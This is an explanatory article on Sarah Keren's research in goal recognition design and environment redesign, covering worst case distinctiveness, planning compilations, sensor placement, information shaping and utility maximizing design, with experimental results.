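# Sarah Keren on goal recognition design and safe multi-agent collaboration

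## Measuring how long an agent's goal stays hidden, and changing the setting to reveal it sooner

Sarah Keren is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. She studies how to design settings for autonomous agents so that others can tell what the agents are trying to do and the agents work better together. Technion's *Assistant Prof. Sarah Keren* dates her doctorate in information management engineering to 2018, and Technion's *Dr. Sarah Keren Joins CS* (2021) names Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas as her supervisors. She then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, the last jointly with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and joined the Technion's computer science faculty in 2021. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Encouraging Autonomous Agents to Behave Nicely* (2025), which announces a talk in October 2025, lists her as a senior lecturer, equivalent to assistant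 professor, and head of the Collaborative AI and Robotics (CLAIR) lab. Her doctorate was on goal recognition design (GRD), which involves analysing and changing a setting in advance so that an observer can recognise any agent's goal early.

GRD takes its tools from classical planning, the basic form of automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions from a known start to a goal and the outcome of every action is certain. A classical planner describes the world as a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before anyone can take it), a list of facts it makes true, a list of facts it makes false, and a cost. For example, to step from one floor tile to the next, a walker must be standing on the first tile; afterwards "walker on first tile" is false and "walker on second tile" is true. A plan is a sequence of actions that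 ends with every goal fact true, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones. There are often many optimal plans, and most of what follows depends on that.

Goal recognition is the reverse problem. An observer knows the start, the available actions and a list of goals that the agent (from here on, the actor) might have. The observer watches some actions and tries to work out which goal the actor is pursuing. In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that ordinary planning software could do this. If the actor behaves optimally, a goal stays on the list only as long as some optimal plan for it fits the actions seen so far. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses their formulation, defining a recognition task as a planning task, a set of possible goals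 and a sequence of observations.

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) analyze a setting before anyone has acted in it, so there are no observations to work from. The designer asks how long an actor could go on before its goal became clear, and which changes to the setting would shorten that time. The analysis has to cover every route an actor might take, whereas ordinary goal recognition only needs to explain the route someone took. The possible uses they list include intrusion detection and help for people with cognitive difficulties, so the observer may want to stop the actor or assist it, and the analysis is the same either way.

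### Worst case distinctiveness

The 2014 model assumes that actors follow optimal plans, that the outcomes of actions are certain, and that both the actor and the observer see everything that happens. Keren and others later relaxed all three assumptions. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) explicitly state a further condition, that the actor ignores the observer and so neither hides its goal nor tries to show it.

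Under these assumptions a sequence of actions is *non-distinctive* if it is the opening of an optimal plan for one goal and also the opening of an optimal plan for a different goal. An observer who has seen only that sequence cannot tell the two apart. The worst case distinctiveness (WCD) of a setting is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence:

$$WCD = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{nd}} |\pi|$$

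Here $\Pi_{nd}$ is the set of non-distinctive sequences and $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in a sequence $\pi$. A lower WCD is better for the observer. Every shorter opening of a non-distinctive sequence is also non-distinctive, so an optimal actor's journey starts with an ambiguous stretch (possibly of zero length) and, once it becomes revealing, stays that way. After the observer has seen more than WCD actions, at most one goal on the list still fits. If none fits, the actor has broken an assumption, perhaps by taking a detour or by heading somewhere that isn't on the list.

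The running example is an airport hall. Passengers enter at the middle of one wall and walk to one of two gates, domestic or international, in the far left and far right corners. They move one square at a time, forwards or sideways. Each gate is six steps away, four up the hall and two to the side. A passenger who walks straight ahead for four steps is on a shortest route to both gates and doesn't reveal which one they are heading for until they turn at the far wall, so the WCD is 4.

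Placing one barrier directly in front of the entrance stops passengers from taking their first step straight ahead. Every passenger has to turn left or right at once, so the first step reveals which gate they are heading for, and the WCD falls to 0. Both gates are still six steps away, because a passenger can take the two sideways steps at the beginning instead of at the end. Keren and colleagues also show a layout that reaches 0 with more barriers, which they consider worse because of the extra barriers.

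WCD is an upper limit on how long an agent can keep its goal hidden, so a high WCD doesn't mean that agents generally hide their goals for that long. Even without the barrier, a passenger may happen to turn left at the door, and the observer then knows the gate immediately. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) uses a corresponding minimum for people who want privacy, which is the number of steps for which an actor's goal is certain to stay ambiguous whichever optimal path it takes. In a grid of the same shape, this minimum is 0 although the WCD is 4, and raising it to 4 requires removing four actions.

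### Finding the number with an ordinary planner

The direct way to compute WCD is a breadth-first search. The program tries every one-step opening, then every two-step opening, and so on, and drops an opening as soon as it fits only one goal. To check whether an opening still fits a goal, the program must solve a new planning problem from the point the opening has reached. It must do this for each remaining goal at each opening, which takes a lot of computation in any setting with many equally short routes.

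The alternative in the 2014 paper, *latest-split*, is a compilation that rewrites the question as a single planning problem existing software can solve. For a setting with two goals, the compilation places two imaginary actors at the start, one for each goal, and gives each actor its own copy of every fact so that the planner can track both. At first the planner can use only joint actions, in which both actors do the same thing. At any moment it may use a free action called DoSplit, which permanently ends joint movement. The actors then move separately, and one has to reach its goal before the other continues. The order doesn't affect the answer, but fixing it saves the planner from examining every way of interleaving the two actors' moves. The problem is solved when both actors have reached their goals.

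A separate action keeps its ordinary cost, $C(a)$. A joint action costs $2C(a) - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small reduction that makes it cost slightly less than two separate actions. A planner that minimises total cost will therefore delay the split for as long as it can, and the number of joint actions before DoSplit is the WCD.

In the airport, with a discount of 0.1, two actors who never move together have a total cost of 6 + 6 = 12. If they share three steps and then take three separate steps each, the total is 3 × 1.9 + 6 = 11.7. If they share four steps and then take two each, it is 4 × 1.9 + 4 = 11.6. Sharing a fifth step, towards the left-hand gate, brings the joint part to 9.5. The left-hand actor then needs one more step, but the other needs three to walk back across the hall, so the total rises to 13.5. The lowest total is therefore 11.6, with the actors separating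 after four steps.

The method fails if the discount is large enough to offset the cost of a detour, because the actors would then stay together along routes that no optimal actor would take. With unit costs, the smallest possible detour costs 1, so the total discount, $\varepsilon \times WCD$, has to stay below 1. The WCD is not known in advance, but it cannot exceed the second-highest optimal cost among the goals, because the shared part of two journeys cannot be longer than the whole journey to the goal that costs less to reach. Any $\varepsilon$ below 1 divided by that second-highest cost is therefore safe. For the airport, any $\varepsilon$ below 1/6 is safe, including 0.1.

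Most settings have more than two goals, but the program only needs to compare them in pairs. A sequence that leaves three goals open also leaves open every pair among them. The longest non-distinctive sequence therefore appears when the program compares the right two goals, and the WCD of the whole setting is the largest WCD of any pair. Five goals make ten pairs, so there are ten planning problems, each with at most twice the original number of actions. A single problem with all five actors would need up to 31 versions of each action, one for every group that might still be moving together.

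### Choosing what to take away

The designer can use this measure to decide how to change the setting. In the 2014 paper, the only permitted change is to remove an action, as the barrier does when it rules out one particular step. The designer first makes the WCD as low as possible and then, among the designs that reach that value, picks the one with the fewest removals. The optimal cost of reaching each goal must stay the same, which Keren and colleagues think of as protecting the user's comfort. So an airport that identified passengers early by sending them on a longer route would not count as a solution.

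The obvious algorithm tries removing every single action, then every pair, and so on, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The pruned version uses two complete plans that the WCD calculation has already produced, which are for different goals and share the longest ambiguous opening. The WCD cannot fall while both plans remain possible, so the program only tries removing actions in one of them. After each removal, it recomputes the WCD, gets a new worst-case pair and branches again. It abandons a branch as soon as the best plan for some goal gets worse, since removing more actions cannot improve it.

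In their 2019 paper, Keren and colleagues prove that the pruned search still finds an optimal redesign if the order of the changes doesn't matter, if adding changes to a forbidden set never makes it allowed, and if no change creates a new non-distinctive path. Removing actions meets the last condition only because of the cost constraint. Without it, a designer could block every shortest route to a gate, making a longer route optimal. That route might share more steps with the way to the other gate than the old one did, which could increase the WCD.

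### What the experiments found

Keren and colleagues ran their tests on four benchmark domains from Ramírez and Geffner's work on plan recognition: grid navigation, a second grid domain called IPC-grid+, package logistics, and block-words, in which the actor stacks lettered blocks. They created 710 instances from random combinations of goals of varying size and limited each run to 30 minutes. The paper gives average run times without a unit.

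| Domain | Instances | Time, breadth-first | Time, latest-split | Pruned redesign finished | WCD lowered | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 94 | 20.3 | 0.4 | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| IPC-grid+ | 163 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 220 | 59.6 | 27.5 | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Block-words | 233 | 45.6 | 1.9 | 63% | 9% | 1 |

Latest-split was faster than the breadth-first method in every domain, by a factor of about fifty in grid navigation and only about two in logistics. In logistics and IPC-grid+ it was faster even though it expanded more search states, because each state took little computation, whereas the breadth-first method had to solve new planning problems at every step.

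Pruning mattered even more for redesign. In half an hour, the pruned search finished 95% of the grid navigation instances and 63% of the block-words instances, while the exhaustive search finished 9% and 11%. In one IPC-grid+ problem, forbidding a single move between two neighbouring places reduced the WCD from 4 to 0.

Still, the pruned search lowered the WCD in only about one in five instances across the whole set. The time limit can explain only part of this. In grid navigation, the search ran to completion in 95% of instances and found an improvement in 21%, so in at least 74% it finished without finding one. The same subtraction gives at least 72% for logistics, 54% for block-words and 38% for IPC-grid+. More time might have helped most in block-words, where over a third of the searches were cut off.

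When a completed search failed to reduce WCD, the more likely reason is that the cost constraint ruled out useful changes or that WCD was already 0. In the airport example, a barrier can reveal the goal sooner without lengthening the walk because the passenger can take the same six steps in a different order. If both gates were instead at the end of one long corridor, every shortest route would begin with the corridor. Any barrier in it would lengthen someone's walk or cut off a gate, so no permitted removal would reveal the goal sooner. Allowing slightly longer walks might help in such places, but the 2014 experiments did not test this.

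The 2019 results look more encouraging. Keren and colleagues report that, with two goals per problem and at most four changes, removing actions lowered the WCD in 67% of grid navigation problems, 50% in IPC-grid+, 40% in block-words and 53% in logistics. Problems with two goals are easier, since a design for many goals has to lower the WCD of every pair that ties for the worst. The average drops were also small, between 0.43 and 1.34 steps. The logistics figure seems inconsistent with another table in the same paper, which gives an average WCD of 0 for fully observed logistics problems with optimal actors and so would leave nothing to reduce. Removing actions did not help in any instance of intrusion detection or a space-station maintenance task, two of the four domains new to the 2019 paper.

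Outside work has mostly focused on speed. A rival formulation by Tran Cao Son and colleagues, which uses a logic-programming technique called answer set programming, ran up to 30% faster than latest-split on the problems where Keren and colleagues could compare the two. Pozanco and colleagues found a much larger gap. Their program first uses a modern planner to generate a library of the optimal plans to every goal, up to a thousand of them, and then calculates the WCD of each candidate design by comparing how the stored plans begin. They could not obtain the original benchmarks, so they built 300 new problems with three to five goals each. On the problems that both programs could improve, theirs took an average of about 1 second in block-words, compared with 64 for the 2014 code, and 8 seconds on a grid, compared with 345. The average final WCD was the same in three domains and slightly lower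 with the new program on the grid (1.8 against 2.2).

The share of problems that improved was still low, at about 16% for the measures of transparency and privacy under a 15-minute limit. Pozanco and colleagues require only that every goal remain reachable, not that the shortest routes keep their length, so their task lacks the constraint that probably held back many of the 2014 searches. Their program instead ran out of time in settings with very many optimal plans, such as some of the grids, because it was still compiling the library and had not yet tried a removal. Latest-split avoids this step because it never lists the optimal plans, but it has to solve new planning problems for every design it considers.

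## Adapting the method to imperfect agents and imperfect observers

One barrier is enough in the airport hall because passengers take shortest routes, each step takes them where they intended, and the observer sees every step. A designer who can't rely on all three assumptions needs a different model, and often a different kind of change. In their 2020 survey of the field, Keren and colleagues divide a setting into an environment, an actor and an observer. The environment determines what each action does. The actor has a set of *legal plans*, which are the plans it might follow given the designer's assumptions about it. The observer has a sensor model, which links each action to what the observer sees. A separate design model lists the permitted changes, the limits on them and the score they should improve.

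Papers after 2014 relax one or two of the original assumptions at a time, and the choice of model depends on which assumption fails.

| What fails | What the model does instead | Changes that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sometimes go wrong | Measures the expected cost before the goal becomes clear | Removing actions, finer sensors |
| Actors take detours | Adds longer routes, up to a limit, to the legal plans | Removing more actions, as with a longer barrier |
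| Actors lack information | Derives plans from what the actor believes | Telling the actor selected facts |
| Observers miss or confuse actions | Counts steps until the *observed* actions reveal the goal | Adding or refining sensors, removing actions |
| People follow no simple rule | Learns a model from their behaviour | Blocking or unblocking squares |

### When actions go wrong

Suppose a passenger reaches the intended square only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on a random neighbouring one. With the barrier in place, a first step to the right no longer proves that the passenger wants the right-hand gate, since someone heading left could have landed there by accident. As Keren and colleagues recount, Christabel Wayllace and others handled this by replacing plans with policies, which give an action for every situation the actor might land in. WCD then becomes the largest expected cost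 an actor can incur before its goal is clear.

Wayllace's group also defined expected-case distinctiveness, which weights each goal by its likelihood. With WCD, a rare international passenger can determine the whole layout, which a designer may not want if nineteen passengers in twenty fly domestic. In 2020, *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, by Wayllace, Keren and colleagues, combined uncertain outcomes with an observer who sees only part of what happens. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* later dropped the assumption that agents in such settings find the best policy.

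### Actors who take detours

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, give actors an allowance for detours. A plan $\pi$ for goal $g$ is legal if

$$C(\pi) \le C^*(g) + b_g$$

where $C^*(g)$ is the cost of the best plan for that goal and $b_g$ is the allowance. They study two kinds of actor. *Bounded non-optimal* actors may take any route within the allowance, perhaps because they don't know the building well. In *bounded deception*, only actors heading for one sensitive goal have an allowance, and they use it to follow an optimal route to some other goal before turning back.

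The airport barrier can fail merely because passengers wander. If every passenger is allowed two extra steps, a passenger can walk round the barrier, return to the centre line and reach the middle of the far wall after six steps. Both gates are then two steps away, and an eight-step journey is legal for either, so the WCD is 6, the same as without the barrier. The 2015 paper also finds that the barrier helps only if the allowance is below two steps, though it uses a slightly different hall, in which the WCD for optimal actors is 3.

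With four spare steps, a deceptive passenger can hide their goal for as long as this hall allows. Someone who wants the left-hand gate can take two steps right and four forward, as an optimal passenger to the right-hand gate might, and reach the right-hand gate after six steps. Crossing to the left-hand gate takes four more, for a total of ten, which is the six steps of the shortest route plus the four spare ones. The barrier makes no difference because this route never uses the step it blocks.

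The survey's remedy is a longer barrier. For example, a wall could run from just in front of the entrance to the far side. Anyone who started up the wrong side would have to return to the entrance, so each wrong step would add two steps to the route, and four spare steps would allow only two steps of deception. Both shortest routes would still take six steps.

Detours also require a new compilation. Latest-split relied on the two imaginary actors taking their lowest-cost routes. The 2015 version makes each actor's number of actions equal its optimal cost plus its allowance, with the actor idling at its goal if it arrives early. Because both lengths are fixed, the planner can lower the total cost only through the discount on shared steps, so it again delays the split as long as possible.

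The extra legal plans make the calculation slower. In grid navigation, the average time to compute WCD rose from 0.17 seconds for optimal actors to 1.22 seconds for wandering ones, using the faster of two compilations. In block-words it rose from about 1 second to 377 seconds, and the calculation did not finish within half an hour for a fifth of the problems.

Increasing the allowance can never lower WCD, and in the experiments WCD climbed steadily as the allowance grew. Keren and colleagues gave each actor four spare steps and allowed up to four removals (two of each in logistics), then ran the search for an hour. Removing actions still lowered WCD in 42% of grid navigation problems, 61% in IPC-grid+, 35% in block-words and 87% in logistics, with average drops between 1.3 and 4.5 steps. These shares are well above those of 2014, but the results are loosely comparable because every problem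 had only two goals, the logistics problems were smaller, and actors with spare steps start with more ambiguity for a designer to remove.

### Actors who know too little

An actor may also take a poor route because it lacks information, and an observer who knows more can use this. In *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents*, Keren, Xu and colleagues (2020) let the observer reveal selected facts, which must be true, before the actor sets out. The aim is to change the actor's plan so that its behaviour shows its goal sooner.

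Their example comes from the Wumpus world, a textbook puzzle on a grid with hidden pits and monsters. The actor feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to a monster, but it cannot tell which direction either comes from. It plans optimistically, assuming that unknown squares are safe if that gives a shorter route, but acts cautiously, entering only squares it knows to be safe. Among equally short routes, it takes the one that requires the fewest assumptions. It replans whenever it discovers that an assumption was wrong.

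At first, an actor may go up whichever of two goals it has. After two steps it feels a breeze, goes back one square, turns right and gets stuck, because it cannot confirm that any further square is safe. Its goal is still unclear after four steps, so the WCD is 4. If the observer instead tells the actor that a particular square to the right is safe, an actor with the second goal prefers to start by going right, since that route requires less guesswork. An actor with the first goal still goes up, so the first step reveals the goal and the WCD is 0. If the observer also reveals that a square on the upward route is safe, actors with either goal may go up again and the ambiguity returns. Giving the actor the complete map also produces a WCD of 4.

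More information can therefore make recognition harder, so the pruned search from the earlier work, which is reliable only if no change can increase WCD, no longer applies. The basic algorithm for information shaping again searches exhaustively, over sets of facts up to a budget. For each set, it runs the actor's planning method for every goal and measures how long the resulting behaviours coincide.

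To save time, the program first builds a causal graph for each goal, showing which facts can influence others on the way to that goal. It then ignores any fact that appears in none of the graphs. For instance, if the actor needs a key to enter each goal, there is no point in revealing the location of a key that opens neither. Keren and colleagues prove that if the actor uses an optimal planner, this pruning leaves at least one best solution.

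They tested the method on seven benchmark domains, with 40 problems in each and one or two facts to reveal. With an optimal planner as the actor, the average WCD fell by less than 0.3 steps in four domains and by 2.2 to 3.9 steps in the other three, two of which were versions of the logistics problem. Pruning raised the share of Wumpus problems that finished within the limits from 10% to 21%. When the actor used a faster planner that does not guarantee optimal plans, pruning raised the share for one logistics domain from 43% to 92%. But building the graphs takes time, and with that planner, pruning was slower in four of the seven domains on the problems that were completed both with and without pruning.

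The observer can't make false statements, but it still has a good deal of power. In the Wumpus example, it does best by withholding a true fact about which square is safe. Keren and colleagues mention that a collaborative designer could require that the actor's costs not rise, but their basic formulation doesn't include this constraint. It also assumes that the actor doesn't know the observer's goal. An actor that did know might question why the observer was telling it about that particular square.

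All the changes so far are made before the actor moves. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) let the observer intervene while the actor is on its way. They propose a different measure for this because they find weaknesses in the existing ones. They place the problem between passive recognition and a strategic two-player game.

### Observers who miss things

If the observer sees everything, a goal stays hidden only while the actor's behaviour fits more than one goal. An observer that misses some actions may also fail to recognise behaviour that fits only one. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) therefore redefines WCD as the largest number of steps an actor can take before the observed steps reveal its goal. It also adds sensor placement as a new kind of change.

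The survey illustrates this with the airport. The barrier is in place, but no sensor covers the square to the right of the entrance. When a passenger steps right, the observer detects nothing, so the passenger may still be at the entrance and may yet go left. The goal stays hidden for one step, even though seeing that step would reveal it, so the WCD is 1. A single sensor on that square makes both possible first steps visible and reduces the WCD to 0. Without the barrier, the sensor would not help with passengers who walk straight ahead, so the setting needs both changes.

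Real sensors can also confuse one action with another. In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) represent the observer's input as tokens. Each action can produce one or more possible tokens, several actions can share a token, and an empty token stands for an action that the observer misses. A path is non-distinctive if at least one token sequence it might produce also fits another goal. Because the likelihood of each token is ignored, WCD is calculated as if noise always works against the observer.

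In the adapted compilation, each imaginary actor takes its own actions and then "declares" the token that the observer would receive. The discount applies when both actors declare the same token together, so the planner looks for two journeys that may differ at every step but look the same to the observer for as long as possible.

Keren and colleagues then built several sensor models by hand and compared the average WCD under each. In both logistics and block-words, WCD was lower when the observer could identify the object involved in an action than when it knew only the type of action. In logistics, the average was 1 with full observation. It was 1.2 when the observer could not see packages being loaded or unloaded and, for everything else, knew only which truck, plane or package was involved. When the observer knew only the type of action, such as "a truck drove somewhere", the average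 was 13. The corresponding figures in block-words were 5.3, 6.1 and 8.5. Some of the logistics problems did not finish, so the averages may not cover the same cases, but the gap between 1.2 and 13 is large enough to matter when choosing sensors.

Better sensors can never increase WCD, which is an advantage over information shaping. Keren and colleagues prove this for any refinement, meaning a change after which the observer still sees every action it saw before and can still tell apart any actions it could already distinguish.

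Better inference does not remove the need for design. *WoRD* (2026) uses noisy measurements of a moving agent to estimate in real time which of several targets it is heading for. It notes that when WCD is high, optimal plans for different goals may begin with the same long sequence of actions. During that sequence, a recogniser cannot use the actor's movements to tell the goals apart, however good its statistics are.

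### Using the same calculation to stay private

The privacy paper also shows how an actor can keep its goal ambiguous by using the route that the planner finds when it computes WCD. The actor runs the calculation for its own goal against every other goal and follows the route with the longest ambiguous opening. There may be several such routes, but Keren and colleagues prove that, for an optimal actor, they all leave the same distance to the goal once the ambiguity ends, so the actor loses nothing by taking whichever one the planner returns.

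Actors can sometimes change the sensors as well. In the paper's example, a person turns off a phone's GPS, so the observer must rely on the rough location given by the nearest mobile phone mast. In tests on a 25-by-25 grid, having each group of four squares share one token raised WCD by about 10% on average. Turning off GPS also makes the person's own navigation worse, so the paper proposes that users compare the two WCD values and decide whether the gain is worth that loss.

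An actor who does this violates the basic model's assumption that actors ignore the observer. The observer's guarantee still holds, because WCD covers every legal plan, including the most secretive. It fails only if the actor exceeds the detour allowance. The actor's guarantee is weaker, because if the sensors are noisy, the route can stay ambiguous for WCD steps, but an unlucky reading may expose it earlier.

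An actor that wants others to understand its goal can adapt its own behavior instead of relying on changes to the environment. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) looks for plans that bring the observer's estimate of the goal as close as possible to the actor's real goal. This requires a cooperative actor, whereas a barrier also works on people who have no interest in being understood.

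### How well the assumptions fit people

Most of the experiments so far used software agents. Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, examined people as observers, using data from an earlier study by Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush. In that study, 30 people watched a robot arm reach for one of two equally distant objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. Each person saw 14 movements, seven towards each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

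People responded fastest to the movements that stayed farthest from the object that was not the goal. For one goal this was the straight line, but for the other it was the most curved path. If people judged goals by efficiency, they should have responded fastest to the straight line in both cases.

Treger and Kaminka simulated the task and ran several recognition algorithms that assume an efficient actor, including Ramírez and Geffner's. The best of these accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times ($R^2 = 0.39$), and a formula for the legibility of robot movement accounted for about 5%. They then wrote a hybrid that compares a movement with a library of known ones and assumes an efficient actor if nothing matches, which accounted for 69%. The hybrid had an advantage because its library contained the same 14 movements that people saw, but when they removed the movement under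 observation from the library, the figure rose to 80%. The evidence comes from 14 movements in a single task, and they caution that they have not tested the hybrid on human responses elsewhere.

The result is partly encouraging for GRD, because people were slowest when the beginning of a movement overlapped with a movement towards the other object, which is the kind of overlap WCD measures. However, many of the overlapping movements were inefficient, so a WCD based on optimal plans would have missed them. A designer planning for a human observer may need to count routes the observer has seen before as legal plans, even if no efficient actor would take them.

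People do not always act rationally. Wilken, Cohausz and Schaum (2023), in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition*, studied two leading planning-based recognisers that had been tested only on perfectly rational agents in artificial settings. They found that adding a classifier trained on observed behaviour improved recognition in a real setting, especially after only a few observations. *GRAML* (2025) trains a recogniser to handle suboptimal behaviour and goals that change over time.

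Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, bring learning into the design itself. Keren is one of the authors. They start with a model of how the actor behaves, which can be a formula or a neural network trained on people's choices. They simulate that actor in a large number of random layouts, compute the WCD of each and train a second network to predict WCD from the layout. The program then searches for a changed layout $w'$ that minimises

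$$\mathcal{L} = WCD(w', h) + \sum_i \lambda_i \left(c_i(w, w') - B_i\right)$$

where $w$ is the original layout, $h$ the behaviour model, $c_i$ the cost of the changes of type $i$, $B_i$ the budget for them and $\lambda_i$ the weight on that budget. Because the predictor is a neural network, the program can calculate which single change should lower this total the most. It makes that change, or the next best one if the first is impossible, and repeats.

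On 6-by-6 grids with optimal actors, the learned method lowered WCD about as much as exhaustive search and took 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13-by-13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor the pruned search from 2014 could finish a layout within an hour. The learned method did better there than greedy searches that pick one change at a time, and for large budgets it was about three times as fast as the faster greedy search.

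The faster calculation makes "WCD" a weaker measure. The behaviour model predicts one route per goal, and the program counts how many opening steps those routes share, whereas the original measure covered every optimal route. The goal of someone who departs from the predicted route may stay ambiguous for longer, so the result is a forecast for one kind of actor and no longer an upper limit.

To test whether the forecast was useful, Kasumba and colleagues first paid 200 online workers to play 15 navigation games each on 6-by-6 grids. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of the next moves by people left out of the training data, and a network trained on the workers' moves predicted 84%. Some of the difference may come from people choosing another equally short route, which the 2014 model already allowed.

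In a second experiment, another 200 workers walked through 30 layouts, each worker seeing either the original versions or those produced by one of three design methods. The designs based on the learned human model led to the fewest shared steps between people with different goals. A standard inference program also identified people's goals more accurately in those layouts from only part of each walk. This is the most direct evidence that GRD can work on people, but each method could make up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, a far heavier intervention than one barrier. The inference program also used the same learned model of behaviour as those designs, which may have favoured them.

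The method still assumes that the setting doesn't change by itself, that the observer sees everything, and that people keep behaving as they did in the training data. Kasumba and colleagues also warn that more accurate models of people could be used for unethical surveillance. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning*, the 2025 journal version, takes the same overall approach.

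## Redesigning an environment for better performance and fewer surprises

Goal recognition design helps an observer, and the passengers in the airport gain nothing from the barrier. A designer can also change an environment to benefit the agent acting in it. *Redesigning Stochastic Environments for Maximized Utility* (2017), by Keren and others, treats these as two cases of one problem, in which a designer changes an environment to raise some utility. The designer's utility is independent of the agent's in goal recognition design, and the two are the same in the *equi-reward* case, which is called utility maximizing design from here on.

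The two aims can overlap in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control a task together and the robot has to work out what the person wants. In simulated tests for *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy* (2026), rearranging the objects on a table made the robot's guesses more reliable.

### Designing for a shared reward

*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. The robot sometimes slips and ends up somewhere it didn't intend. Before it starts, the designer can move furniture or lay high-friction tiles that make slipping less likely. Removing a chair may open a shortcut, but it may also open a corner where the robot gets stuck. A budget limits the number of changes, since people still have to use the room.

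They model the room as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each outcome of an action and the reward for each step. The agent follows the best possible policy, and $V^*$ is the total reward it can expect from the start. The designer looks for the sequence of changes $\Delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\Delta \text{ allowed}} V^*(E_\Delta)$$

where $E_\Delta$ is the environment after those changes. The order can matter, because a docking station, for instance, needs a power outlet first. If several designs are equally good, the cheapest wins.

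Since the designer and the agent have the same goal, one planner can plan for both. The compilation puts design actions at the beginning of the agent's planning problem. Each design action uses one unit of the budget. A "start" action then ends the design phase and lets the agent act in the changed room. A planner that maximises total reward will choose the best changes as part of its solution.

Design actions carry no penalty in the basic version, so the planner has no reason to avoid useless ones. Giving each action a small penalty $c$ solves this, and with a budget of $B$ changes, the final design can be worse than the best one by at most $cB$. The experiments used a penalty of 0.0001 and at most three changes, so the loss was at most 0.0003.

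### Why optimistic estimates are safe

The compilation does not use the fact that only the agent's actions have uncertain results, while a design change always does what the designer expects. Keren and colleagues therefore also wrote Best First Design, a separate search over designs. Its queue holds partial designs, each with an estimate of the best result that further changes could bring, and finished designs, each with its exact expected reward. The search repeatedly takes the most promising entry and stops when that entry is a finished design.

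The search is certain to find the best design as long as no estimate is too pessimistic. Suppose the robot needs ten steps on average and the budget allows one change. The estimates are six steps without the chair, eight without the table and nine with a new tile. The program examines the chair first and finds the true figure is seven. It can stop there, because the true figures for the table and the tile cannot be lower than eight and nine. But if the true figure for the table were five, the estimate of eight would be too pessimistic and the program would return the wrong design.

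To get an optimistic estimate, the program solves an easier version of the environment. It can treat facts as still true after an action would have made them false, or it can let the agent choose the outcome of each action. In the second case, a robot that can choose not to slip gets no benefit from a high-friction tile, so the estimates no longer show where a tile would help. They are still optimistic, and the search still finds the best design, but it has to examine more options.

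These estimates are not safe for goal recognition design, because an easier environment may give the actor new optimal routes. If those routes are more ambiguous than the real ones, a good design will look bad. Pozanco and colleagues have since built a redesign method that is meant to work with any measure, but only where every action has a certain outcome.

Keren and colleagues tested their methods on five domains from the International Planning Competition and on the vacuum robot. Each domain had ten small problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The table gives the average fall in the agent's expected cost, with the number of problems solved in brackets.

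| Domain | Examples of permitted changes | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box World | Relocate a truck, make wrong turns rarer | 28% (8) | 42% (8) | 44% (7) |
| Blocks World | Make dropped blocks rarer | 21% (6) | 24% (3) | 24% (3) |
| Exploding Blocks World | Make dropped blocks rarer | 42% (10) | 42% (9) | 42% (9) |
| Triangle Tire | Add spare tyres, make flat tyres rarer | 44% (9) | 51% (8) | 54% (6) |
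| Elevators | Add a lift shaft, make falls rarer | 22% (9) | 24% (7) | 18% (1) |
| Vacuum robot | Move furniture, add high-friction tiles | 15% (8) | 17% (6) | none solved |

Most of the benefit came from the first change. A larger budget can't make the best design worse, so the apparent decline in Elevators reflects averages that cover fewer problems as the budget grows. The program solved only one Elevators problem with three changes. Both the compilation and Best First Design reduced computation by up to 30% compared with an exhaustive search.

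Keren and colleagues also tried a faster planner that does not guarantee the best policy. With this planner, one change in Elevators reduced the expected cost by 25% but also lowered the agent's probability of reaching its goal by 0.33. A designer who uses approximate planning needs to check both.

### Grouping changes under a better one

Many possible changes have little or no effect, and evaluating each one wastes time. *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) avoids much of this work by using *dominating* changes. One change dominates another if it is at least as good whatever other changes the designer has made, so its value can serve as an optimistic estimate of the other's value.

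In the living room, the program divides the floor into zones. To estimate the value of removing one chair, it calculates the value of clearing all the furniture from the chair's zone. It stores the result and reuses it for every other piece of furniture there. If clearing the whole zone would hardly help, the program can set all those pieces aside after one calculation. The dominating change doesn't have to be possible. The program can replace a tile that reduces the chance of slipping from 50% to 10% with an imaginary one that reduces it to zero.

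Estimates based on clearing a whole zone are safe if the order of the changes doesn't matter and no change can make the agent worse off. Keren and colleagues show that both conditions hold when every change only gives the agent more actions, whereas the airport barrier takes one away. An optimal agent can ignore any action it doesn't need. The proof therefore depends on the robot planning well, and a vacuum cleaner that wanders at random could get stuck in the newly opened corner.

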